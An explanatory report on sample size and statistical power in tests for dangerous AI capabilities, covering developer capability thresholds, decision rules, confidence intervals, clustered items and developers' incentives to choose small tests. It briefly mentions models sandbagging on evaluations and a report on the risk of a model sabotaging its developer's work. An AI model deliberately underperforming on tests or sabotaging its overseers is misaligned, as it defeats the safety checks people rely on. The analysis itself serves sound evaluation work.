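# Small samples and low statistical power in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

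## Capability thresholds and the verdict "not demonstrated"

Developers of the most capable AI models run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems on their own, or dramatically speeding up AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a safety framework that sets levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards that go with each level. The main purpose of the evaluations is to find out whether a model has reached a threshold.

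Every such test is a sample. The developer gives the model a limited number of questions or tasks (items), lets it attempt each one a limited number of times (runs), or recruits a limited number of people (participants) to work with its help. Someone then has to infer from the results what the model could do in general. With a small sample this inference is imprecise, and often the most anyone can report is that the test did not demonstrate that the model crossed the threshold. How reassuring that result is depends on the sample size and on an easily overlooked choice about what happens to a model when the evidence is unclear.

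### Three thresholds from the developers' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the latest rewrite of its framework, describes the original September 2023 version as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, Anthropic would adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could use to run it).

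Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July 2026, sets a capability threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons with catastrophic potential and to deploy them. Anthropic then plans to maintain protections that include automatic filters on dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, a continuing search for jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) and tighter security. A separate, higher threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

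OpenAI distinguishes two levels of cyberattack capability. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a model at Critical could open unprecedented ones. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* reports that a model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if, without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to defenders) in multiple hardened, real-world critical systems. A model also reaches it by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level objective. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached this level, it paused Astra-related activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's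 *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The definition may change, since OpenAI said that month that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. A model could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could run at double its baseline rate, plausibly because of automation rather than more staff or computing power. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate means making that gain in one year. The planned response includes ambitious security projects,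 risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews, and logging all critical AI-development activity and using AI to search the logs for threats.

These definitions describe what a person, a team or a company could do with the model in the world, and none of them includes a test score. A developer cannot observe that capability directly without letting the harm happen.

### From threat scenario to safeguards

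Applying a definition of this kind to reach a decision starts with a threat scenario. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes the early steps in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI. The assessor names a threat actor, a means of harm and a target. For instance, a person without technical expertise might use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The choice of actor matters a good deal, because the same model may give a skilled group enough help to reach a capability threshold but leave a novice far short of it. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the threshold to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder with some rungs already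 in place.

The next step is a proxy test, a safe task that stands in for the harmful one. In the cyber case this is often a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. The institute's template requires the assessor to justify the choice of tasks with expert opinion or with experiments that establish a baseline. The test may be fully automated, automated with human oversight, or an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the AI's help. As CSIS points out, safe tests cannot fully reproduce an advanced laboratory, a classified network or a real crisis, so a proxy test always differs somewhat from the harmful task.

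Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A percentage alone doesn't show how many challenges or attempts it is based on. It also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test through better instructions, tools or repeated tries.

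Someone must then judge what the score means for a threshold defined only in words, and the frameworks do not specify how. Anthropic's policy states that the company cannot yet say in any detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based its conclusion about Astra on internal evaluations and expert assessments. The deciding evidence need not be a test result. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that Anthropic declared its AI-research threshold met in November 2026 based on what it expected from future models. Safeguards come last and depend on the judgment about the threshold.

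The developer handles nearly every step itself. It writes the threshold, designs the proxy test, decides how many items, runs or participants to include, carries out the test, and interprets the result. Anthropic's AI-research threshold counts as met "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds. The company's thresholds for weapons and for AI research specify no minimum number of items or participants. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists shortfalls it found in October 2024, after a year under its framework. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company believed the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, and it may well have been right, but it was assessing a gap in its own tests.

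Outsiders do some of the testing and review. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to evaluate Astra before deployment. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, gained the power to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. By the time outsiders review a finished report, however, the developer has already set the size of the test.

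### What a small sample can and cannot tell

To introduce the statistical terms with an everyday case, suppose an amateur basketball league handicaps any player who makes at least 70% of her free throws in the long run. An official watches each newcomer take ten shots. One newcomer would make 75% in the long run, though nobody knows this, and she makes six of her ten.

The gap between her score of 60% and her true rate of 75% is sampling error, the difference that chance alone produces between a sample and the thing it samples. She could score this low without missing on purpose. A confidence interval is the range of true values compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. For six hits in ten, the standard exact method gives a range of about 26% to 88%. The official has learned rather little, because the range is wide and the 70% line lies well inside it.

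If the league lets a player who has crossed the line play without a handicap, that is a miss. If a player whose true rate is 60% makes eight shots by luck and receives the handicap, that is a false alarm. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a crossing, or an effect, of a given size when it is real. It rises with the number of shots and with the player's distance above the line, so a test may have high power to detect an excellent shooter but hardly any to detect one who is just good enough. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test with a given sample size would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. In an uplift trial, it is the smallest true difference between people with AI help and people without it that the trial would probably reveal.

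In a test of an AI model, the items, runs and participants correspond to the shots. Each is a separate source of sampling error, because other items might have been easier, another run of the same item might have ended differently, and other participants might have been more skilled.

### Who carries the doubt

A result like six in ten is inconclusive. The league needs a rule for such results, as do developers and regulators, and there are three to choose from.

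Under a show-crossing rule, the model counts as below the threshold unless testers demonstrate a crossing, and the public bears the risk of an unclear result because it brings no new safeguards. Under a best-estimate rule, testers compare only the measured score with the threshold, so sampling error can harm either the public or the developer. Under a rule-out rule, the model counts as over the threshold unless testers exclude a crossing, and the developer bears the risk of an unclear result because it brings stricter safeguards.

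These rules can give the basketball player different verdicts. With six hits out of ten, she avoids the handicap under the show-crossing and best-estimate rules but receives it under the rule-out rule. With eight hits, she also receives it under the best-estimate rule, while the other two verdicts stay the same because the interval (now about 44% to 97%) still contains 70%. Even ten hits out of ten leave the lower end of the interval at 69%. If the league requires a 95% interval that lies wholly above 70%, a ten-shot test therefore has zero power to demonstrate a crossing, and even the best shooter in the country would play without a handicap.

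Small samples work against the tested party under the rule-out rule. A newcomer avoids the handicap only if she makes three hits or fewer, so a player with a true rate of 60%, who should not receive it, would receive it about 19 times in 20. For an AI developer, such false alarms mean delay and expense over a model that did not need the safeguards. More shots would help this player, whereas under the show-crossing rule more shots could only hurt a player who should receive the handicap.

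The frameworks do not use these names, and their wording is not consistent. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That is close to a rule-out rule, since a model near the line would not qualify. The present phrase "if we determine" is closer to a show-crossing rule, though for AI research Anthropic may act on an acceleration it only expects, and need only find it plausible that automation is the cause. OpenAI applied the rule-out rule when it said that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra. The commentator thezvi noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google, in summarizing its own assessment, likewise cannot rule out various thresholds.

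The burden of proof is clearer once a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic recommends that the developer then make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, which puts the burden on the developer. It therefore matters a great deal who bears the burden earlier, when it is still uncertain whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Under a show-crossing rule, the favorable verdict "not demonstrated" means only that the data fail to establish a crossing. They may also fail to exclude one. "Demonstrated absent" requires the whole interval to lie below the threshold. The ten-shot test returns "not demonstrated" for every player, good or bad, so its verdict gives no information about any of them. CSIS mentions a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI help on the completion of multistage work. From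 that description alone, a reader can conclude only "not demonstrated". To know whether the trial also excluded a dangerous effect, the reader needs the interval and the size of effect that would be dangerous.

### The inability argument

The distinction matters most for the common "inability argument" that a model is safe because it cannot do the harm. According to the AI Security Institute, people implicitly make this argument whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The institute set out to make it explicit as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. Safety cases have long been used in aviation and nuclear power.

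The assessor tests the system on the easiest of the dangerous tasks, reasoning that a system that fails at this one is very likely to fail at the harder ones too. This saves a great deal of testing, but it makes the whole case depend on a few results. If the test of the easiest task misses a real ability, the conclusions about the harder tasks also lose their support.

The institute considers its template a good and indicative argument for systems of low enough ability, but says confidence in the argument should decrease as results approach a threshold. It gives several reasons: the tests may not represent the risky ability, the threshold may be too high, so that a model below it is already unsafe, and the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). These concerns are all about whether the test measures the right thing, and a larger sample would do little to resolve them.

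Sampling error is another reason for the verdict "not demonstrated", and here a larger sample does help. A margin of error of fifteen percentage points either way hardly matters when a model scores fifty points below the threshold. When a model scores only ten points below, that margin includes the threshold, so the result supports "not demonstrated" rather than inability. A test that was large enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's, even if its items are the same.

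For more capable systems, the institute proposes adding other arguments, above all that safeguards would prevent misuse, although it expects these to still rely on some claims of inability. Anthropic faced this difficulty in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI-research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, rather than rely on those assessments alone.

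## How sample size changes the verdict

Given a threshold and a model's true ability, we can calculate how much a larger sample helps. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at a 50% success rate on a proxy test, and the model would solve 60% of all the items that could have gone into that test. The model has crossed the threshold, but nobody knows it. The developer follows the show-crossing rule with a one-sided test at the 5% level, so it declares a crossing only at a score that a model exactly at the threshold would reach at most 5% of the time. This is slightly more lenient than the basketball league's 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on either side.

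### The worked example

For n independent items and a true success rate p, the chance of exactly k successes is C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. With 20 items, a model exactly on the threshold (p = 0.5) scores 14 or more 5.8% of the time, just over the 5% limit, and 15 or more 2.1% of the time. The critical score is therefore 15, or 75%. A model with p = 0.6 solves 12 items on average and reaches 15 in only 12.6% of tests, so the developer fails to detect that it has crossed the threshold about seven times in eight.

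As the number of items grows, the critical score falls toward 50% and the model's results cluster more tightly around 60%. The table gives the exact figures, along with those for a model whose true rate is 40%.

| Items | Score that demonstrates a crossing | Chance that a 60% model reaches it | Score that excludes a crossing | Chance that a 40% model gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 or more | 13% | 5 or fewer | 13% |
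| 50 | 32 or more | 34% | 18 or fewer | 34% |
| 100 | 59 or more | 62% | 41 or fewer | 62% |
| 200 | 113 or more | 86% | 87 or fewer | 86% |

The customary power of 80% takes about 160 items.

The last two columns show the rule-out rule, under which the same percentages count against the developer. The developer has to prove that the 40% model is below the threshold (statisticians call this an equivalence or non-inferiority test). The proof fails, producing a false alarm, in 87% of tests with 20 items, 38% with 100 and 14% with 200.

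The best-estimate rule counts any score of 50% or more as a crossing. Under this rule, a 20-item test misses the 60% model 13% of the time and raises a false alarm over the 40% model 24% of the time. The second figure is larger because a score of exactly 10 out of 20 counts as a crossing. With 100 items, the two error rates fall to about 2% and 3%. With 20 items, the best-estimate rule misses far less often than the show-crossing rule but raises many more false alarms. The show-crossing rule would hardly ever raise one, since a 40% model scores at least 15 out of 20 only about once in 600 tests.

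The best-estimate rule is still unreliable near the threshold. A model with a true rate of 52% scores below 50 on a 100-item test about 31% of the time. Quality engineers face the same problem when they approve manufacturing processes against a minimum standard. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) proved that a process whose true quality equals the standard passes with a probability that tends to one half, and found in data on 880 manufactured dimensions that such borderline cases are common.

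### No successes at all

A model that fails every item looks safe under any rule, but the result excludes only success rates above a limit that depends on the number of items, n. If the true success rate is p, the model fails n independent items in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The limit, at the one-sided 95% level, is the rate at which this probability equals 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

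If a model succeeds on 0 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. That limit falls to 14% for 0 of 20 and 1% for 0 of 300. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail every item on a 20-item test about 12% of the time.

The bound applies to a single attempt, but a person who wants to cause harm can often try again. If the true success rate is 14%, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether that matters depends on the threat scenario. A failed break-in may alert the defenders, and a failed laboratory step may use up scarce material, but exploit code is easy to regenerate.

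Bounding one model's rate of harmful answers takes fewer prompts than comparing two low rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to detect a halving of a 1% rate with 80% power, compared with the 300 clean results that bound a single model's rate at 1%.

### Distance from the threshold

The worked example put the model ten percentage points from the threshold. The number of items needed falls steeply as the gap grows. A good approximation is

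n ≈ [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the threshold, p₁ the true rate, 1.645 the constant for a one-sided 5% test and 0.842 the constant for 80% power. The gap stands in the denominator and the whole expression is squared, so half the gap takes about four times the items. For a threshold of 50%, allowing for the whole-number steps of the exact test:

| True success rate | Items needed for 80% power |
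|---|---|
| 48% or 52% | about 3,900 |
| 45% or 55% | about 620 |
| 40% or 60% | about 160 |
| 30% or 70% | about 40 |
| 20% or 80% | about 18 |
| 10% or 90% | 8 |

A small test is enough for a model far below the threshold. With eight items, the rule-out rule clears any model that solves at most one, and a model with a true rate of 10% does so 81% of the time. With 20 items, the rule clears the same model 99% of the time. A developer who reports a small test of a plainly weak model may thus have done enough, and requiring hundreds of items would waste money. *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (2026) drew the general lesson for manufacturing: choose the sample size by how reliable the pass-or-fail decision has to be, and expect to need much larger samples near the threshold.

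The developer does not know in advance how far the model is from the threshold and has to guess from earlier models. A cautious guess puts the model close to the threshold, which requires a large test.

Careful selection of items can also reduce the number needed for some purposes. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated models' accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with many thousands of questions, from a curated subset of 100, with an average error under 2%. One method it examined picks items whose outcomes predict the outcomes of other items. This method can be inaccurate for a model that specializes in one domain, such as one with an unexpected dangerous skill. The subset also stands in for a larger existing test, and many dangerous abilities have no such test.

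### Miller's formulas

Later work on error bars for AI tests mostly builds on *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) by Evan Miller of Anthropic. Miller treated the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. The aim is then to estimate the model's average score over that population, which is close to what a capability threshold is about.

For a test with right-or-wrong items, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the measured score. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller recommended that developers print the standard error and the number of items beside every score, and that they carry out a power analysis before running a test. For a comparison of two models on the same items, his sample-size formula is

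n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

δ is the minimum detectable effect. The z terms are 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 for 80% power. The term ω² measures how much the gap between the models' true abilities varies from item to item, σ² measures the noise between runs on the same item, and K is the number of runs per item for each model.

In Miller's example, the run noise is zero and ω² is 1/9, so detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 2.8² × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 items. He therefore suggested that new tests contain at least 1,000. That advice suits comparisons between rival models a few points apart, but not every capability threshold. As the table above shows, judging a model forty points from the threshold takes less than a hundredth as many items.

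The formula can also be solved for the minimum detectable effect of an existing test. A developer with a fixed set of items can use this to decide whether the test is worth running. The same reasoning applies to the number of participants in an uplift trial, but there the two separate groups each add noise.

### Runs and items

Running each item several times is often cheaper than writing new ones, so it is tempting to count 20 items with ten runs each as 200 attempts. Miller's framework shows why this goes wrong. With K runs per item, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

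(variance between items + variance between runs / K) / n

Extra runs shrink only the second term. The first reflects which items the developer happened to choose, and only a larger n reduces it.

How much repeated runs reduce the variance depends on how difficulty varies across items. Miller considered a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. In that case, two runs per item cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds.

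Repeated runs can help much less on real items. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, with two versions of the instructions and five runs for each, and LeetCode's own judge marked the 15,840 answers. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model whose answers varied most.

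If evaluators had pooled all the runs as if they were independent, their intervals would have been about half as wide as they should be for new problems of the same kind. For these particular 99 problems, the same intervals would have been about twice as wide as they should be, because pooling treats lasting differences in difficulty between problems as run-to-run noise. The first error is usually the relevant one for a capability threshold, because the threshold concerns what a model can do in the world and the test problems are only a sample of that.

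In that study, the median correlation between runs of the same item was 0.744, where 1 means that all runs of an item end alike. To get the effective sample size, statisticians divide the number of attempts by 1 + (K − 1) × correlation, where K is the number of runs per item. Twenty items with ten runs each are therefore equivalent to 200 / 7.7, or about 26, independent attempts, and adding more runs per item cannot raise that figure above 27. This reduces the developer's power from the 86% in the worked example to a little over 20%.

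The zero-success bound has the same problem. If a model fails all 200 attempts spread over 20 items, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.5% on its success rate. That is a fair bound for another run of the same items, but the model might still reliably solve up to 14% of the possible items.

Zhou and colleagues measured one set of problems at one fairly low temperature (the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary between runs), and they warn that the share of run noise may be larger elsewhere. A developer could eliminate that noise by lowering the temperature further, but Miller advises against it. In his true-or-false example, doing so triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4, because the model then always gets an item right if it was merely inclined toward the right answer, and always gets the others wrong.

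A fixed budget is usually best spent on new items first. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a planned allocation, which spent the budget on more items and then on differently worded instructions.

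Some repetition is still useful. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that with only one run per item, an evaluator cannot tell whether further runs would have ended the same way. Repetition also makes sense when new items are expensive relative to runs. Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of runs per item as √(run variance × c_p / (item variance × c_g)), where c_p is the cost of a new item and c_g the cost of a run. In their data, repetition becomes worthwhile once an item costs about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per item are best when it costs about 88 times as much. Ratios of that size are plausible for tests of weapons knowledge, because specialists have to write and check the items.

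An average score can also hide a dangerous capability. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines a model A that solves every item 10% of the time and a model B that always solves half the items and never the other half. B has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But if the user can check each answer, as a hacker can check whether an exploit works, repeated attempts bring A to 100% while B stays at 50%. A developer who runs each item once would see A fail nine items in ten and might well conclude that it is less dangerous than B.

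### Related items

A model also tends to pass or fail similar items together, such as ten questions about one laboratory protocol or ten break-in exercises built from the same template. Miller recommended clustered standard errors, which add a term to the ordinary variance for how scores within each group vary together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this correction tripled the standard error.

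The calculation of effective sample size also works here, with the number of related items per source in place of the number of runs. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested it on real results, including those from a benchmark of school mathematics problems generated from templates. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 percentage points. When they came from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The correlation within a template was about 0.74. At that level, doubling the problems per template from five to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%, and 20 items from four templates are worth about five independent ones.

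The other benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real programming tasks from 12 software projects. Tasks from the same project were much less correlated, at about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 drawn at random. Forty tasks from eight projects gave as much as 40 drawn at random.

An ordinary confidence interval does not reveal the problem. In the ten-template design, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time, and they were about as wide as in the 100-template design. Qiu's correction, which resamples whole templates, raised this to 85%. When all 40 programming tasks came from a single project, intervals with the same kind of correction never contained the true score, because one project gives no information about how projects differ. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation before the test from other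 data, such as earlier models' results on the same items. On SWE-bench, the results of ten earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Developers who keep item-by-item results for each model already have the data they need for this estimate.

### Comparing models on the same items

Sometimes the verdict rests on a comparison, for instance with an earlier model that the developer has already judged to be below the threshold. Then it helps to give both models the same items and analyze the difference in their scores on each one. The variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B), where the covariance measures how much the two models tend to do well or badly on the same items. In Miller's example, a correlation of 0.5 between the models' item scores reduces the variance by a third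 without adding any items.

Wang, who works at Meta, used millions of results to measure how much pairing and averaging help. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming items, two models that each answer about half of them correctly must differ by about 12 percentage points before an unpaired analysis can tell them apart. Either pairing, which compares the models item by item, or averaging many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

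In apparent contradiction to this, Zhou and colleagues found that extra runs add little, but they looked at the precision of one model's score, which is still affected by the difficulty of the chosen items. Wang subtracts one model's result from another's on the same item, which removes most of the item's difficulty and leaves mostly run noise, which extra runs reduce. The settings also differ. Wang found that at a temperature of 0.2, item noise dominated even in paired comparisons.

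Developers cannot use pairing when they compare a score with a fixed pass mark, which is the situation Zhou and colleagues describe. They can use it to show that a new model is no more capable than its predecessor, but that argument is only as good as the verdict on the predecessor, which may itself have come from a small test.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Miller's interval relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that the average of a large sample approximately follows a bell-shaped curve. Miller states that the theorem applies to tests with many items. Specialized tests tend to be small because good items are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of a 510-document contract analysis test, which cost an estimated $2 million to build.

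Researchers used simulation to check how well the standard 95% interval works with small samples. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 sets of results at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 simulated tests in all. They then counted how often the interval contained the true rate. It did so less than 95% of the time at every size, and even with 100 items the figure was only 92.5%. Bootstrapping, a popular method that resamples the test's own results many times, did no better.

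The standard error formula √(s(1 − s)/n) breaks down completely when a model fails or passes every item. The measured score s is then 0 or 1, so the standard error is 0 and the interval shrinks to a point. Taken literally, this would let a developer clear a model under a rule-out rule after a single failed item. Under a show-crossing rule, success on a single item would demonstrate a crossing. Intervals that are too narrow make a verdict look firm when it isn't, which favors whoever carries the burden of proof.

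Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements that are just as easy to compute. The Wilson interval moves the center away from 0 and 1 and always has a positive width. The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that all success rates are equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. For zero successes out of 20, both give an upper limit of about 16%, and the exact method this report used for the free throws gives about 17%. The earlier figure of 14% is lower because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. When the items come in related groups, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave correct intervals at all sizes in the simulations. Miller's clustered standard errors did not give correct intervals when the test was small.

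This criticism has moderate practical importance. Wang notes that with 100 items the errors matter only in the tails, and a shortfall of two or three percentage points will seldom change a verdict. Counting runs as items, or ignoring that items are related, makes a much bigger difference. But with 10 or 20 items, or for scores near 0 or 100%, the standard formula is unsuitable. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* concludes that the necessary statistical methods already exist but are adopted unevenly.

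### Several tests at once

Developers rarely rely on a single test, and the way they combine results can sharply raise the rate of misses. If a model would truly solve 60% of the items on each of three independent tests, and each test has 100 items and the same 50% threshold, a single test detects the crossing 62% of the time. A developer that declares a crossing only when all three tests demonstrate one would detect it 24% of the time (0.62 × 0.62 × 0.62). With 20 items in each test, that falls to 0.2%.

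If a crossing is declared when any one of the three tests demonstrates it, the chance of detection rises to 95%. False alarms also become more common, with a rate of up to about 13% for a model exactly on the line in all three. Researchers usually guard against this with a correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With three tests, the permitted error rate for each falls to 1.67%, the critical score rises from 59 to 62 out of 100, and the power of each test drops from 62% to 38%. With ten tests, the critical score is 64 and the power of each test is 24%.

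The damage is greatest when a model has crossed the threshold in only one respect, for example if it can help with just one step of making a weapon. The developer has one chance to notice, with a probability of 38% or 24%. The correction for multiple tests comes from research in which false discoveries are the main danger, and there is a case for leaving it out where a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If the rule instead requires all three tests to rule out a crossing, the burden shifts again, and the developer of a model at 40% gets clearance only 24% of the time.

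These figures assume that the tests are independent. Overlapping tests tend to agree anyway, so requiring them to agree reduces power less, but their agreement also adds less evidence.

Pooling avoids much of the loss. Wang proposes turning each result into a z-score, which is its distance from the reference value in standard errors, then dividing the sum of the z-scores by the square root of their number (or weighting them, if some tests matter more). Suppose the model solves 57 out of 100 items on each of the three tests. No test reaches the critical score of 59, so a developer who judges them separately reports three times that nothing was demonstrated. But each z-score is 1.4, and the combined score is 4.2 / √3, or 2.4, which is above the 1.645 that a one-sided test requires.

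*JudgeSense* (2026) studied how much AI graders' verdicts change with the wording of their instructions. In one of its four tasks, 13 of 20 separate comparisons were too small to detect an effect of the size they reported. The study therefore based its main claims on pooled data, and it warns that a small estimate from an underpowered comparison is not evidence of a small effect. However, pooling assumes that the tests measure roughly the same ability. Averaging a strong result in virology with weak results in chemistry could hide the important virology result.

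### When a small test does find a crossing

The 20-item test shows that the 60% model has crossed the threshold only if the model solves at least 15 items (75%), so every such result overstates its ability. The average score among tests that reach 15 is about 78%, which puts the model 28 points above the threshold when the true margin is 10. The average among tests that show a crossing is about 63% with 100 items and about 61% with 200.

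Statisticians call this the winner's curse, or a type M error (M for magnitude). The exaggeration grows as power falls. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) found a median power of only 13% in a collection of medical trials and calculated that significant results at that power overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average, close to the 2.8 for the 20-item test. At 40% power the factor is still 1.58, according to *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019). *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites an extreme case from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, in which power was 6%, significant results were 9.7 times too large, and 24% of them pointed in the wrong direction. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found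 both exaggerated effects and effects in the wrong direction in simulated comparisons of language models.

Researchers have also observed the effect directly, by drawing small samples from large collections of real data. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* did this with recordings of brain activity. At a sample size of 30, the average power was about 10%, and 98.6% of the significant features looked more than five times as strong as in the full data. *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings* related brain injuries to lost abilities. The samples of 30 patients that gave a significant result put the share of explained variation at 0.26 on average, about twice the figure from the larger samples. A stricter significance level, such as a correction for multiple comparisons, would have increased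 the exaggeration, because only the most exaggerated results would have passed.

An exaggerated finding in a safety test errs on the side of caution, but it can lead a developer to make the follow-up test too small. A developer that measures 78% on its small test and plans a larger one to confirm the crossing would calculate that 18 items give a power of about 80%. That is correct for a model with a true rate of 78%. For the actual model, with a true rate of 60%, the power is 21%, so the larger test would end with the verdict "not demonstrated" in about four cases out of five.

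## Economic theory on a tested party that chooses the sample size

The calculations so far took the number of test items as given. In practice the developer usually chooses it, and the choice affects the developer's chance of a favorable verdict. Economists have long studied parties in this position, mostly drug companies that run the trials used to decide whether their own drugs are approved. A small model helps show how the economists' results apply to capability tests.

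### A model of the developer's choice

Suppose a developer pays a cost c for each item. If the verdict is that the model is below the threshold (call this clearance), the developer gains B, because it can release sooner and do without the stricter safeguards. If the clearance is a miss, the developer also expects to lose L through liability or damage to its reputation. Its expected payoff from a test with n items is

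P(clearance) × B − P(miss) × L − c × n

Let money be counted in items, so that c = 1, and let clearance be worth 1,000 items. Assume for now that L is zero and that the developer knows how capable its model is. With the same 50% threshold and one-sided 5% tests as before, these are its most profitable choices:

| Decision rule | Model at 60% (has crossed) | Model at 40% (has not crossed) |
|---|---|---|
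| Show-crossing | As few items as allowed; clearance is certain with 4 or fewer | The same |
| Best-estimate | 1 item; 40% chance of clearance | About 75 items; 96% chance |
| Rule-out | 5 items; 1% chance | About 230 items; 92% chance |

Under the show-crossing rule, a perfect score on four items is not enough to show that a model has crossed the threshold, because a model exactly on the threshold would get that score 6.25% of the time. Every further item costs money and, if the model has crossed the threshold, raises the chance that the test detects it.

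The rule-out rule reverses this for the 40% model. Its developer needs evidence to get clearance, so it buys items until one more would cost more than the added chance of clearance is worth. The developer of the 60% model has almost no chance of clearance but may still try. Its model fails five items in a row about 1% of the time, so a five-item attempt is worth about ten items on average and costs five. With 20 items, the chance of clearance falls to about one in 600, and the attempt is no longer worth its cost. A minimum test size is therefore useful under the rule-out rule too, because it makes trying for a lucky clearance more expensive.

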